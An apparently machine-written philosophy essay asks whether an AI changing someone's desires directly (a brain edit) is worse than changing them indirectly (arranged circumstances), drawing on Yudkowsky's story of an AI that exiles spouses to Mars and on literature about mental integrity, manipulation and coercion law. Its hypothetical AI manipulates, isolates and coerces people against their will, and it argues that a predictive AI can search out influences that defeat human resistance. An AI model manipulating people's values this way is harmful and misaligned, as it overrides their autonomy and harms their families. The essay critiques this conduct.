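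Paharia and colleagues infer a more specific explanation from another experiment, which is that people don't automatically ask why someone chose to act through somebody else. In the experiment, 142 people judged the price rise. Those who first read that company X might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity judged it more harshly (5.42) than those who read this only after giving their rating (4.40). When the company raised the price itself, the rating was 6.36. But the suggestion about publicity also gives people new information that discredits the company, and it isn't a bias to judge the company more harshly because of it.

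The origin of an intuition doesn't settle whether it is correct. Cushman and Young (2011) point out that people's judgements can fit a philosophical principle even though nobody reasoned from it, because some other mental process produces the same pattern. This counts against treating the leniency as ordinary people's considered view about indirect harm, but it doesn't show that no good principle supports the pattern.

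The most useful result for the cases of Edwin and Ian is that knowledge and control account for much of the leniency. A company that sells a drug can plead that it didn't know or control what would happen next. The AI can't, because it designed Ian's neighbour, chose his settlement and was 99 per cent sure of the result. None of these experiments, though, tested how people judge a change of desire, such as Ian no longer wanting to go home. The patients who paid $9 a pill still wanted the drug to cost $3.

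## The view that altering the mind directly is worse

The legal theorist Christoph Bublitz argues that the route an intervention takes to the brain makes a difference. The AI reached Ian through his eyes and ears, and it reached Edwin some other way. In *Why Means Matter*, a chapter on how the law should treat attempts to change people's minds, Bublitz defines indirect interventions as stimuli that people perceive through their external senses, and direct interventions as those that reach the brain any other way. As on the medium test, a drug is direct and a sermon is indirect. An image that flashes by too quickly to notice is also indirect.

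Bublitz accepts that talk and drugs both change the brain, so he does not distinguish them by saying that talk acts on the mind and drugs on the brain. He made this point in a comment to which the ethicists Focquaert and Schermer (2015) replied in *Moral Enhancement*. He also does not define directness by the number of causal steps. He imagines one person watching psychedelic patterns on a large screen and another taking a hallucinogenic pill that produces the same visions. Light from the screen sets off the brain's visual processing as soon as it hits the retina, whereas the body has to digest the pill, break it down and carry it across the blood-brain barrier. The screen would therefore be more direct if directness depended on the number of steps. On Bublitz's definition, the pill is direct and the screen is indirect, and directness does not come in degrees.

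Bublitz thinks the route matters chiefly because of control. People can look away, stop listening, or doubt what they hear, but they have no comparable way to refuse a drug that is already in their blood. He also argues that direct interventions misappropriate the brain's mechanisms. A drug that made people trusting, for example, would trigger the brain's trust mechanisms when nobody had done anything trustworthy. That objection seems fair, but it cannot separate the two routes by itself, because a con man also produces unearned trust and does so through the senses. The case for treating the routes differently therefore has to rest mainly on control.

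Bublitz concludes that the law should ban direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and should presume that indirect ones are permissible, above all those that count as free speech. This presumption would not excuse what the AI did to Ian, because shipping a man to a remote settlement is kidnapping regardless of the effect on his marriage. But suppose the AI leaves Ian at home and arranges for the neighbour to rent the house next door. Nobody lies to him or confines him, and within a year he has fallen in love with her and out of love with his wife. Bublitz's rule would make it a crime for the AI to cause the same change by drugging his coffee, but arranging the rental would presumably be lawful.

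### Taking part in the change

Focquaert and Schermer, writing about deliberate attempts to make people morally better (moral enhancement), think the contrast between direct and indirect interventions stands in for a more important one between active and passive interventions. An active intervention requires effort from the person it changes, while a passive one produces its effect by itself. Cognitive behavioural therapy is active because it does little unless the patient works at changing how she thinks. Deep brain stimulation is passive because electrodes implanted in her brain take effect without any further mental effort from her. They place drugs somewhere between the two.

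The therapy patient can also watch herself change. If she becomes less anxious but also less careful, she can welcome one change, resist the other, or stop going. This matters to Focquaert and Schermer because someone who can accept or refuse changes as they come helps decide who she becomes. They think passive interventions put her autonomy and identity at greater risk. They accept that people on medication can reflect on its effects and stop taking it, but they claim that direct changes are more likely to hamper reflection because they are abrupt or hidden.

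Bublitz doubted that activity was the right test. He imagined a government screening a film about Yezidi refugees that changes many viewers' opinions on immigration, although they only sit and watch. Someone who takes LSD may spend hours examining her altered perceptions and asking what they mean. A doctor can turn off a brain stimulator in minutes, but nobody can undo a course of psychotherapy. Bublitz concluded that control is what matters, and that activity is relevant because it usually goes with control. Focquaert and Schermer mostly agreed and said they would consider treating active participation as one part of control.

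They may have conceded too much, because reflecting during a change is different from reflecting after it. A patient who stops taking a pill can judge its effects once it has worn off, by roughly the standards she had before. Edwin's edit never wears off, so when he thinks about it the next morning, he already loves his neighbour, whereas Ian could think about his situation during his first year in the settlement while he still loved his wife.

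But direct and indirect changes can both have the two features that Focquaert and Schermer say hamper reflection. The AI could edit Edwin's mind a little each night for six years and leave him a note every morning describing the change. Ian has no idea that anybody chose his neighbour for him. By Focquaert and Schermer's reasoning, the slow, open edits might leave Edwin more room to reflect than the hidden plan leaves Ian.

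### A right to mental integrity

In "Crimes Against Minds" (2014), Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel point out an oddity in the criminal law: cutting off someone's hair without permission can be a crime, but deliberately making someone suffer mentally often is not. They argue for a human right to mental self-determination and propose a new offence of severe intervention in another person's mind. Their examples of interference include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant, a covertly operated brain implant, and an online shop that uses subliminal images. Customers take in those images through their eyes, so the protection Bublitz and Merkel want does not exactly follow the line between direct and indirect interventions.

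Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, identify three arguments for this right in the work of its supporters.

One argument for this view appeals to intuition. A barista thinks a regular customer looks wheezy and slips a mild asthma drug into his coffee, so that he breathes more easily for a few hours. Another barista thinks her customer looks down and slips him a mild, fast-acting antidepressant. The second act seems worse, or at least wrong in a further way, although both baristas interfere with a customer's body to about the same degree. A duty not to interfere with minds would explain the difference. It would also explain why it is wrong to hypnotise people against their will, which need not involve touching them.

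The example of the two baristas is weaker evidence than it may seem about whether the means of influence matter, because both baristas use drugs. A third barista could lift her customer's mood just as much by playing a song she knows he loves, and hardly anyone would object. That comparison favours the view that means matter. But customers expect music in a café and can hear it, and a drug might have side effects, so part of the contrast is unrelated to how each influence reaches the brain.

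Douglas and Forsberg also argue from consistency. People justify the right to bodily integrity by saying that each person owns herself, is sovereign over herself, or needs protection from other people's control. If these are good reasons to protect her body, they seem at least as good for protecting her mind, which on many views is more central to who she is. Hypnotizing someone without her consent, for example, is as clear a case of controlling her as any assault.

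The argument from technology is a reply to people who think a separate right is unnecessary. Perhaps in the past people could reach the mind only through the body, so laws against touching people were enough. Douglas and Forsberg describe a trainee neuroscientist who notices that her housemate's leg is sore. At night she creeps into the housemate's room and holds magnets just above the housemate's scalp to dull the brain's response to pain. The housemate feels better, but the trainee has plainly done wrong, and a law against touching would not cover it because she touched nobody.

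Douglas and Forsberg say they are not convinced that these arguments succeed. Douglas is more committed in a later paper, *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024), which is about moral rather than legal rights. He examines a series of wrongful interventions, considers five other explanations of what is wrong with them, and argues that each leaves some of the wrong unexplained.

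All this supports a right over one's mind better than it supports the claim that direct change is worse. Douglas and Forsberg do say that means matter. In their view, spiking someone's drink so that he retches infringes his bodily integrity, but telling him a disgusting story that makes him retch does not. But they also think the right might cover influences that work through the senses, including nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are laid out, and newsfeeds that designers make endless to keep people online.

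### When indirect control breaks the same right

In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), Gabriel Mendlow defends a right "to be free from the direct and forcible manipulation" of one's mind. He wants to explain why the state must never punish people for thoughts alone, even for a firm intention to kill, which can be as dangerous as reckless driving.

Mendlow argues that the state may punish a kind of wrongdoing only if it may, in principle, use reasonable force to stop it just because it is wrong. For example, if the police see a man selling loose cigarettes illegally, they may take them out of his hand simply because he is committing a crime. Mendlow then imagines a device that detects murderous intentions and removes them from the brain without doing any other damage. Using it on someone merely because his intention was wicked would violate his right to mental integrity. Since the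 state may not stop the intention by force on that ground, it may not punish him for it either.

The right is not absolute. The US Supreme Court has allowed prisons to forcibly give antipsychotic drugs to a prisoner who is seriously mentally ill and dangerous, if the treatment is in his medical interest. Mendlow thinks that public safety can outweigh the prisoner's right without cancelling it, which is why the treatment must be no more intrusive than necessary and must stop as soon as possible. He suspects that the right comes from personhood, because a person's thoughts and desires make her who she is more than her actions do.

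Mendlow's premise is about direct change, but he uses it to condemn punishment for thought, which he calls a form of indirect mind control. He finds the same idea in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home. Enforcing such a ban is very different from drugging people, but the Court objected to the aim of controlling what they think. Mendlow adds in a note that similar reasoning may forbid the state to detain people for their thoughts, even when the detention is not a punishment. Holding Ian in a settlement because he loves his wife, until he stops, is very close to this kind of detention. A defender of the equivalence claim could accept nearly everything Mendlow says.

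Mendlow leaves open why ordinary influence does not violate the right. A police officer who starts talking to someone causes perceptions and beliefs that the person may not want, and a school changes children's beliefs for life. He suggests that perceptions may fall outside the right, and that a liberal education engages a child's rational faculties, whereas brainwashing bypasses them. That contrast matters a good deal if it can be defended.

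### If a nudge respects reason, a drug might too

Thomas Douglas tests this view with the example of a prison cafeteria. The staff want prisoners to eat better, so they put the healthiest food at eye level, where people are more likely to pick it. They explain what they are doing, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. Many people think this treats the prisoners as rational, or at least doesn't insult them.

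The philosopher Andreas Schmidt defends such nudges with a practical account of rationality. On this account, a way of deciding is rational in a given setting if it reliably gets the person what she wants there. Most prisoners want to stay healthy, and they tend to take whatever food catches their eye. Moving the salad makes that habit more likely to keep them healthy, so by Schmidt's account it makes them more rational.

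Now suppose that the prisoners drink too little, and the staff openly spray the air with a hormone the body produces when it needs water. Thirst usually leads people to drink when they should, and the spray makes it more reliable. By Schmidt's test, the spray also makes the prisoners more rational. Yet it changes their brains without their consent and bypasses their senses, and it does not seem to treat them as rational people.

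Someone might answer that the salad gives the prisoners a reason and the spray does not. Levy, who defends nudges as well as parity, argues that people take a prominent option as a recommendation. Douglas is sceptical, because studies have mostly found that nudges work no better when people know the intentions behind them, which would be odd if people were taking them as advice. A defender of nudges could say instead that a nudge gives a reason if people respond to it more when they really have that reason. But a thirst hormone might work best on the most dehydrated people, and by this test it would then give them a reason too.

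Douglas presents the case of spraying prisoners as a difficulty both for people who defend nudges and for people who reject every nonconsensual brain intervention. He does not conclude that the spraying is acceptable. In *The Mere Substitution Defence of nudging works for neurointerventions too*, he makes a parallel argument about the claim that nudges are harmless because they only replace one influence with another of the same kind.

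Someone who thinks direct change is worse can stop defending the nudge. She can say that moving the salad does not engage anybody's reason either, and that it seems innocent mainly because so little is at stake. But she must then give up the simple rule that influence through the senses is presumptively acceptable, because she is distinguishing perceptible influence that engages reason from perceptible influence that does not.

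### Whether the right is needed, and how far it reaches

Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, think bioethicists should either define the right to mental integrity much more narrowly or do without it. They argue that some definitions are so broad that people violate the right all the time, which trivialises the serious cases. In serious cases, they argue, familiar ideas such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy and bodily rights already explain most of what is wrong. Edwin's case seems to support their view. The AI operated on his body without consent and overrode his own choice of wife, and it is hard to see what a further right would add. The trainee with the magnets is a better case for the right, since she touches nobody and does no obvious harm, though her housemate could complain of lost privacy.

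Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, replies that rights of integrity, whether over a body, a territory or a set of data, protect a boundary in order to keep the system inside it integrated. The mind's boundary differs from the body's, so a right to mental integrity is not redundant. Not every crossing without consent is a trespass, so the right need not forbid ordinary conversation. Aas admits that the right will be difficult to specify fully.

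His answer to the charge of redundancy is promising, but it does not clearly favour one route over the other. Edwin had fifteen years of memories, habits and promises that fitted his love for his wife, and the AI removed that love overnight. Ian had time to bring the rest of his life into line with the change. But an edit spread over six years could give Edwin the same time, and a sudden bereavement can throw a mind into disorder without anyone altering it directly.

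Other writers limit the right in ways that bear directly on Edwin and Ian. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, survey several definitions, including one by David Birks and Alena Buyx that covers intentionally changing a person's desires by means other than engaging his autonomous thought. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* considers requiring neither harm nor directness. Since news, advertising and quarrels between friends would then infringe the right, it turns to a threshold based on how significant the interference is. Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *The mystery of mental integrity*, restrict the idea to neurotechnologies that bypass reasoning in ways that reliably alienate people from their own mental states.

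| What the right rules out | Edwin's edit | Ian's new love, leaving the kidnapping aside |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory intervention without consent (Bublitz) | Infringes it | Presumptively permissible |
| Changing desires without engaging autonomous thought (Birks and Buyx) | Infringes it | Unclear, since Ian thinks for himself about a choice the AI arranged |
| Any significant interference without consent | Infringes it | Infringes it |
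| Neurotechnology that bypasses reasoning and reliably alienates | Does not infringe it, because Edwin is content | Does not infringe it |

The last row is surprising because a definition that does not count Edwin's edit as an infringement leaves out what most people would find horrifying about it, which is that he feels no alienation at all. A definition that requires a significant change would count the edit, since losing one's love for one's wife is significant however it happens. Tesink and colleagues also show that what the right covers depends on where the mind ends. If the mind extends into notebooks and phones, as the extended mind thesis holds, brain technologies no longer pose a uniquely serious threat to it.

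### A sender who predicts every response

Most of the case for treating direct and indirect changes differently rests on people's ability to resist. Bublitz appeals to control, Focquaert and Schermer to room for reflection, and Mendlow to rational faculties. All three arguments depend on a person being able to notice what reaches his senses, weigh it and reject it. Ian had that ability, but the AI was 99 per cent sure that having it would not save his marriage.

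The AI's foresight alone does not deprive him of anything, just as it did not deprive the sixty men it predicted would give in. But the AI also searched through a great many possible neighbours, rejected those he would have resisted, and sent one he would give in to.

People's resistance to being changed protects them largely because those who want to change them don't know what will get past it, and face consequences when they guess wrong. A doorman, for example, may turn away nearly every impostor who comes to a building. But a burglar who can test disguises on a perfect copy of him until one works will get in at the first attempt. The doorman is as skilled as before and would have stopped the burglar in any of the disguises that failed, but that doesn't make the residents any safer.

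Ian's own responses still limit what the AI can make him want indirectly. If he could only love somebody kind and honest, the AI would have to find him somebody kind and honest, whereas it could have made Edwin wake up in love with a woman who despised him. This difference remains even if the AI can predict Ian's responses perfectly. How much it matters depends on how closely a person's responses follow good reasons. People also fall for flattery and for whoever happens to be nearby, and an AI that searches for whatever works will use those weaknesses wherever they work better than kindness. The limit also does little to protect Ian's marriage, because the neighbour's kindness is a reason to love her but not a reason to stop loving his wife.

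The AI could build a similar limit into an edit. The edit might take hold only if Edwin's neighbour really would be good to him, just as a thirst hormone might work only on people who need water. But the AI would have chosen that limit and could leave it out. Ian's limits are his own, and the AI has to work within them as long as it influences him only through his senses. If Z. M. Davis was right that a superintelligence could find an environment to shift almost any value, working within those limits would hinder it very little.

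Bublitz accepts that people lack full control even over how they react to what they consciously perceive, such as a heartbreaking story. But he suggests that the brain as a whole has more control over the kinds of stimuli that evolution shaped it to process. That is plausible for stimuli that come from other people, who guess badly, get tired and have other things to do. Evolution did not prepare people for a sender that can try out a million neighbours before choosing one. Ian's neighbour influences him in a familiar way, but the process that selected her is as new to his brain as an electrode would be.

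Somebody might reply that rights do not depend on the odds of success. A trespasser wrongs a homeowner even if the door was open, and the AI entered Edwin's mind but not Ian's. On this view the two cases differ in kind, however accurate the AI's predictions were. The position is consistent, but it needs a reason to draw the line at the senses. Mendlow's reason is a person's interest in controlling who he is, but the AI defeated that interest about as thoroughly in Ian as in Edwin. If the reason is instead that Ian could resist, then the odds that he would do so matter, which the reply denies.

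The difference between changing desires directly and indirectly seems to be one of degree if the sender can predict how a person will respond to a message and search for one that has the effect he wants. The difference is large when the person responds mainly to good reasons, because the sender then has to supply them, and smaller the more the person responds to other things. It may disappear when the influence works by repetition alone, as when someone is shown two hundred pictures of smiling couples.

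This weakens only one half of Bublitz's rule, the presumption in favour of indirect change. The ban on direct change stands, because prediction doesn't make it more acceptable to rewire people in their sleep. The presumption is harder to defend because, like the rule of thumb that indirect schemes are milder, it suits senders who often fail to get the effect they want. A legislator could keep the presumption for humans and withdraw it for an AI that hardly ever fails, but she would then be classifying influences by how well the sender can predict their effects, regardless of whether they are direct or indirect.

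## The view that acting through other people adds wrongs of its own

The AI changed Edwin without involving anyone else, but to change Ian it sent him to a remote settlement without his agreement and designed a neighbour so that he would fall in love with her. Someone who thinks the indirect route is worse can accept that Edwin had a right over his own mind, and still object that in Ian's case the AI did more things to more people to reach the same result.

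### The people left behind

Both wives lose a husband. Edwin still remembers his wedding but is now in love with someone else. That is terrible for his wife, but she knows where he is, she can demand an explanation, and if they have children he can still take them to school. The AI left Ian no way of writing home, so for six years his wife doesn't know whether he is dead or whether she should wait. His friends lose him too, although the AI had no interest in ending those friendships. An edit can remove one love and leave the others alone, whereas sending a man away separates him from everyone at home. In Yudkowsky's story, Stephen's daughter loses her father because of a calculation about husbands and wives.

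This counts against some plans for indirect change more than others. If the AI leaves Ian at home and moves the neighbour in next door, Ian's wife is about as badly off as Edwin's, and his friends lose nothing. The extra harm comes from the distance, which the AI could avoid by choosing a different plan.

Broken promises are harder to plan around. Yudkowsky's AI tells Stephen that it is ending his marriage without asking him because he would not willingly break his promises to Helen. But only Helen could have released him from those promises, and the AI did not ask her either. On the first night Stephen has broken no promise, because the AI separated him from Helen without his consent. If he moves in with the verthandi after two years, though, he breaks his vow himself, through a long series of decisions. Edwin, if he ever learns about the edit, can tell his wife that somebody did this to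 him in his sleep. Ian can say something similar, but he also remembers choosing to stay for supper. The indirect route makes Ian take part in the betrayal, and he may go through a period of guilt that Edwin never feels.

A defender of the equivalence claim can reply that the AI broke up both marriages and that Ian's decisions were only steps in its plan. That is a fair answer about blame, but Ian is still left with the guilt.

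Ian also loses the people who would have noticed the change and objected. At home, his sister might have asked him in the second year why he had stopped talking about his wife, and he would have had to think about the answer. Nobody in the settlement knew him before, so only Ian can compare his new self with his old one, and his standards are shifting too. Edwin wakes up among people who will soon see the difference. They can't argue him back into love, but they can tell him that something is wrong, call a doctor, and perhaps find out what the AI did. In the story, any friends who knew Stephen as a husband are also on Mars, and each has his own verthandi and the same motive for letting the subject drop.

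### A partner made to order

Edwin's neighbour had a life of her own before he fell in love with her, whereas the verthandi is five minutes old. She insists that she had nothing to do with the plan, fears that Stephen will hate her for it, and swears that she would never have done this to anyone. The AI agrees and remarks that she could hardly complement anything human if she were like the AI, which means that she has a conscience because Stephen would not love a woman without one.

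It is hard to say whether the AI wronged her by making her for somebody else's benefit. An act doesn't seem to make a person worse off if she would otherwise never have existed, so the AI doesn't seem to have harmed her, provided that her life is worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this difficulty the non-identity problem. The AI might even count billions of contented verthandi as a benefit, if its wish for people to be happy covers them.

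A better complaint is about what the AI built the verthandi to want. In one of his comic novels, Douglas Adams imagined a cow bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so. The cow's enthusiasm doesn't show whether it was right to breed her, because the breeder put it there. The verthandi's attachment to Stephen likewise came from the AI that made her. The AI refused to alter any human mind directly, but it directly set the deepest desires of several billion new minds. It could influence Stephen indirectly only because it had complete control over what the verthandi would want.

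That comparison has a limit. Nobody chooses her first desires, and the verthandi had none for the AI to override, whereas Edwin had fifteen years of marriage behind his. Anyone who thinks the edit was wrong because it overrode Edwin's settled values has to accept that the AI did not wrong her in that way. Parents have sometimes conceived a child partly so that its tissue could save a sick sibling, and many people accept this if the parents also love the child for its own sake. By that standard, what matters is how the AI would have treated the verthandi if Stephen had turned her down. The AI shaped her for a man who has every reason to resent her, she may be unable to want anybody else, and within minutes it has vanished, leaving nobody responsible for her. (Companies already sell AI companions, but it is uncertain whether those programs want anything, while the story stipulates that the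 verthandi is conscious.)

Her dependence also affects Stephen. Before she existed, he could stay faithful to Helen without hurting anyone else. Now staying faithful hurts a woman who has done nothing to deserve it, and the kinder he is, the more this will trouble him. The AI uses his decency against his marriage, and it does nothing like this to Edwin.

The AI could avoid creating a person by choosing a partner who already exists, as in Jiro's version of the story. But then it has to uproot her as well, and she may have loved her husband.

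### Whether the AI manipulated anyone

People who dislike the AI's scheme tend to call it manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle wrote in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) that manipulation gets a person to do something he was not initially inclined to do. But good advice and threats at gunpoint do that too. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), groups most accounts of what makes manipulation distinctive into three families, which hold respectively that it bypasses reason, that it tricks people, and that it puts them under pressure.

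On the strictest version of the first account, manipulation works without any input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Edwin's edit fits this description. Guilt trips and nagging don't, because the target thinks about them a good deal, yet most people would call them manipulative. A looser version, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend, says that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Ian has no idea that anybody chose his neighbour, so by this test the AI manipulated him. Stephen's case is different, because he hears the plan and the forecast on the first night and, if he gives in, will know who arranged it and why.

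The trickery account assumes that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that to manipulate someone is to try to make his mental states fall short of such standards, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous even though his wife, Desdemona, is faithful. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this account, but calls it the most influential one and credits it with avoiding counterexamples that damaged the view of manipulation as hidden influence.

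The trickery account of manipulation doesn't seem to cover Stephen's case, because the AI tells him the truth. But giving someone a faulty desire can also be trickery, so the verdict depends on whose standards determine what is faulty. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's own, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centred. Yudkowsky's AI, if it has any opinion, thinks Stephen should love whoever makes him happiest, so it isn't trying to give him a love it considers faulty. Other philosophers use an objective standard. The AI's plan could count as trickery by that standard, but only if Stephen ought to go on loving Helen, which one would have to establish first.

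Noggle's later "Mistake Account" (2025) is meant to explain both trickery and pressure as ways of leading people into mistakes. Trickery puts people in faulty mental states, while pressure gets them to choose against their own better judgement. If Stephen moves in with the verthandi against his own values, like the dieter in a house full of cake, the AI has manipulated him. If his values have changed too, he is no longer acting against his judgement, so the AI has not manipulated him unless the new values are themselves a mistake. An AI trying to avoid manipulating people would therefore do better to change their values completely than halfway. This makes manipulation a poor name for what most readers fear about the story, though it doesn't refute the account, since there are other ways of wronging people.

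The pressure account puts manipulation somewhere between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Yudkowsky's AI threatens no penalty and won't be there to be upset with Stephen. But Stephen will feel pressure from loneliness and from the verthandi's feelings, and the AI arranged both. Whether this counts as manipulation by the AI depends on whether someone can exert pressure by building a situation and then leaving.

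Massimo Renzo's account best supports the view that the indirect route is worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo holds that a manipulator uses a person's ability to act on reasons, rather than bypassing it, and turns it against itself to serve the manipulator's ends. He regards this as a special way of using someone as a means. The edit doesn't use Edwin's judgement in this way, so this wrong would belong only to the indirect route, and it would remain even if nobody else were involved.

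But Renzo also requires the manipulator to make his target respond badly to reasons, and it isn't obvious that Ian responds badly when he comes to love a funny, kind woman who lives nearby. It also isn't clear that using a man's judgement is worse than bypassing it. Guards might get a prisoner to betray a friend by drugging him until he talks, or by convincing him that the friend has already confessed. A prisoner who was deceived may hate himself more afterwards than one who was drugged, but it doesn't follow that the guards treated him worse.

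### Whether coercion fits better

Joseph Raz says that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves them alone and perverts the way the person reaches decisions or forms preferences. By that distinction, the AI seems to have coerced Stephen rather than manipulated him, because it took away the option he wanted most and left his way of deciding largely alone.

Coercion usually works through a threat, but the AI moved Stephen to Mars without making one. Joel Feinberg ranked ways of getting people to act by how much force they involve, from outright compulsion to simple requests, and the deportation belongs at the compulsion end. The next twenty years look more like what philosophers call manipulating a situation, because nobody forces Stephen to love the verthandi.

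Joel Rudinow describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist there sees through the act, but the rules oblige her to admit anyone a police officer brings in as suicidal. The man has tricked the officer but only manoeuvred the psychiatrist. The political scientist William Riker called the second technique "structuring the world so you can win". Claudia Mills prefers to keep the word "manipulation" for attempts to alter what goes on inside the person, so on her usage the AI would not have manipulated Stephen. The encyclopedia entry describes the difference as real but not yet well explained. When Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious, he arranges Othello's surroundings and tampers with his mind at once.

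"Compulsion" best describes the deportation, but it doesn't cover the change of desire, because the AI would have used just as much force on Stephen if he had loved Helen until he died. Sophie Gibert's view of manipulation suggests a way to assess that change. She argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. The AI infringed plenty of rights when it moved Stephen and separated him from his family. Whether it committed a further wrong when his love faded would then depend on whether he has a right that covers his loves, such as a right to mental integrity. An account on which manipulators are people who don't care whether their influence gives anyone good reasons would suit this AI better than any of the three families, since the AI admits that it "was not programmed to care".

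### What the law requires people to prove

People also influence others by isolating them, winning their trust and making them dependent, and courts have had to decide when this is wrong.

One form of it, controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner, former partner or relative, is a crime in England and Wales. Under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, prosecutors must prove that the accused behaved this way repeatedly or continuously, that the behaviour had a serious effect on the victim, and that the accused knew or ought to have known that it would. A serious effect means that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially harmed their daily life. The maximum sentence is five years.

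*Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance for prosecutors, lists isolation from friends and family first among its examples of such behaviour. Community Care Inform, a resource for social workers, quotes a government definition that includes depriving people of the means needed for "independence, resistance and escape". This fairly describes Mars, which has no transport and no way of calling home. The definition also supports the complaint about Ian's missing friends, since it treats cutting someone off as part of the abuse and not merely as a way to hide it.

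Changing what the victim wants is not itself the offence. The CPS warns that victims may seem to consent as a way of coping with the abuse or adapting to it. Prosecutors should therefore be slow to treat an adaptive preference as consent, but they still have to prove fear or distress. If the AI were Ian's relative, his first years in the settlement would probably be enough. Edwin felt no distress, and the AI acted on him only once, so the offence would not cover his case and prosecutors would have to charge the edit as some kind of assault.

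Unless the victim feared violence, the Act also allows a defence for someone who believed he was acting in her best interests and whose behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. Yudkowsky's AI, which wants people to be happy, might well believe it was acting in their best interests, but its behaviour ought not to count as reasonable.

In cases of undue influence over contracts and gifts, courts look more closely at how a person came to want something. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) lists *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001) among the most prominent cases. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered eight appeals in which a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or his company's. Lord Nicholls explained, using a phrase from 1807, that the court asks "how the intention was produced". If someone produced it by unacceptable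 means, the transaction cannot stand.

The person who complains of undue influence has to prove it. But if she shows that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the court may infer undue influence unless the other party provides one. Lord Nicholls added that a person can be unduly influenced even if she fully understood the transaction or was left no worse off by it. On those principles, neither the AI's honesty nor Stephen's later happiness would be a complete answer to the claim. But the doctrine deals with transactions, such as mortgages, which a court can cancel. A court can't restore a man's love for his wife, and it doesn't treat the loss of that love as something to put right.

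Wills come under a separate and narrower doctrine, as New Square Chambers' *Three Books Conference 2024* (2024) explains. According to the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a will is invalid if pressure overpowered the testator's mind without convincing her that it was what she wanted, but pressure that does convince her doesn't invalidate it. So if Ian's neighbour wore him down until he left her his savings, while he still wanted his wife to have them, the will would be invalid. If she waited until he wanted her to have them, it would be valid. Lies are an exception, since English courts can strike down a will if someone turned the testator against a relative by making dishonest accusations.

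The challenger again has to prove undue influence, usually from circumstantial evidence about what happened in private, and the Law Commission thinks this is too difficult. The Society of Will Writers reports that many lawyers avoid the argument and claim instead that the testator lacked mental capacity or did not know and approve what was in the will. In May 2025, the Law Commission recommended that courts be able to infer undue influence where there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. That would make pressure easier to prove, but a testator's sincere change of mind still wouldn't count as a wrong.

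Alienation of affections, a civil claim in which a deserted husband or wife sues the outsider who broke up the marriage, does treat the loss of love as the injury. A few American states still allow it, including North Carolina, while England abolished its nearest equivalent in 1970. In North Carolina, the claimant must prove that there was genuine love in the marriage and that the outsider's wrongful and malicious conduct destroyed it. So the law compensates Ian's wife for what happened to Ian's feelings, while Ian gets nothing and might even testify for the defendant. The claim grew out of the idea that a husband had something like property in his wife, which is one reason most states abolished it. North Carolina also allows it only against natural persons, so Ian's wife could sue the neighbour but not the AI.

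None of these laws treats merely changing what a person wants as a wrong against him, but that is only weak evidence that it isn't one. Courts can't observe desires directly, and a general ban would cover preaching, advertising and most courtship. Legislators were also thinking of human wrongdoers, who usually have to threaten, lie to or isolate their victims to succeed, and who can be caught doing so. The law is better evidence that isolating people and abusing their trust are wrong in themselves, because it doesn't require proof that the victim's desires changed.

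### Taking the extra wrongs away

A defender of the equivalence claim can accept everything on this list as a further wrong, separate from the wrong of changing someone's desires. A burglar who smashes a window does more damage than one who finds the door open, but the theft itself is no worse. Similarly, the AI may have treated Ian and those around him worse overall, even if changing his love was exactly as wrong as changing Edwin's.

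One can test this with a case that lacks the additional wrongs. Ruth lives alone and plays the violin most evenings, and the AI wants her to stop caring about it. It could edit her brain, or it could quietly change her work rota to give her well-paid evening shifts. Under the new rota, she practises less, plays worse and enjoys it less, and after three years she sells the violin without regret. The AI has not invented any people or broken any promises, and Ruth keeps all her friends. Few people would say that changing the rota is worse than editing her brain, and many would think it milder. So the indirect route probably looked worse in Ian's case because it harmed and used other people and isolated him.

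This reply refutes the claim that indirect change is always worse. But the extra wrongs still matter, because many of people's strongest desires are about other people, and changing those indirectly usually means acting through somebody. The extra wrongs are enormous in the story, where the AI splits up every family that contains both men and women and creates billions of people to order. A direct edit could have left the Grasses married and living with their daughter.

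Direct edits can bring further wrongs too. Once people know that edits happen, everyone has reason to wonder whether their own loves came from one. Edits can also destroy the record of what a person valued. Ian can look back over six years and find the winter when he stopped counting the days, and if he kept a diary, he can read what he felt before that. Edwin has no such period to look back on. The AI left his memories of his marriage accurate, but it could have removed them along with the love, and then Edwin could not have remembered what he had lost or told anyone who wanted to help him. His wife would still have known, which would have given the AI a reason to edit her as well.

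## The view that new circumstances do not alter a person's values

The argument so far has assumed that the AI changed what Edwin, Ian and Ruth want. One reader of Yudkowsky's story denied that it changed what Stephen wants. According to this reader, the AI leaves Stephen's values alone but takes away the life he would prefer, so he settles for the best remaining option. A man who loves the sea may live inland because the jobs are there, and nobody concludes that the move changed what he loves. If Stephen is like him, the AI hasn't changed his values, and it makes little sense to compare his case with a brain edit.

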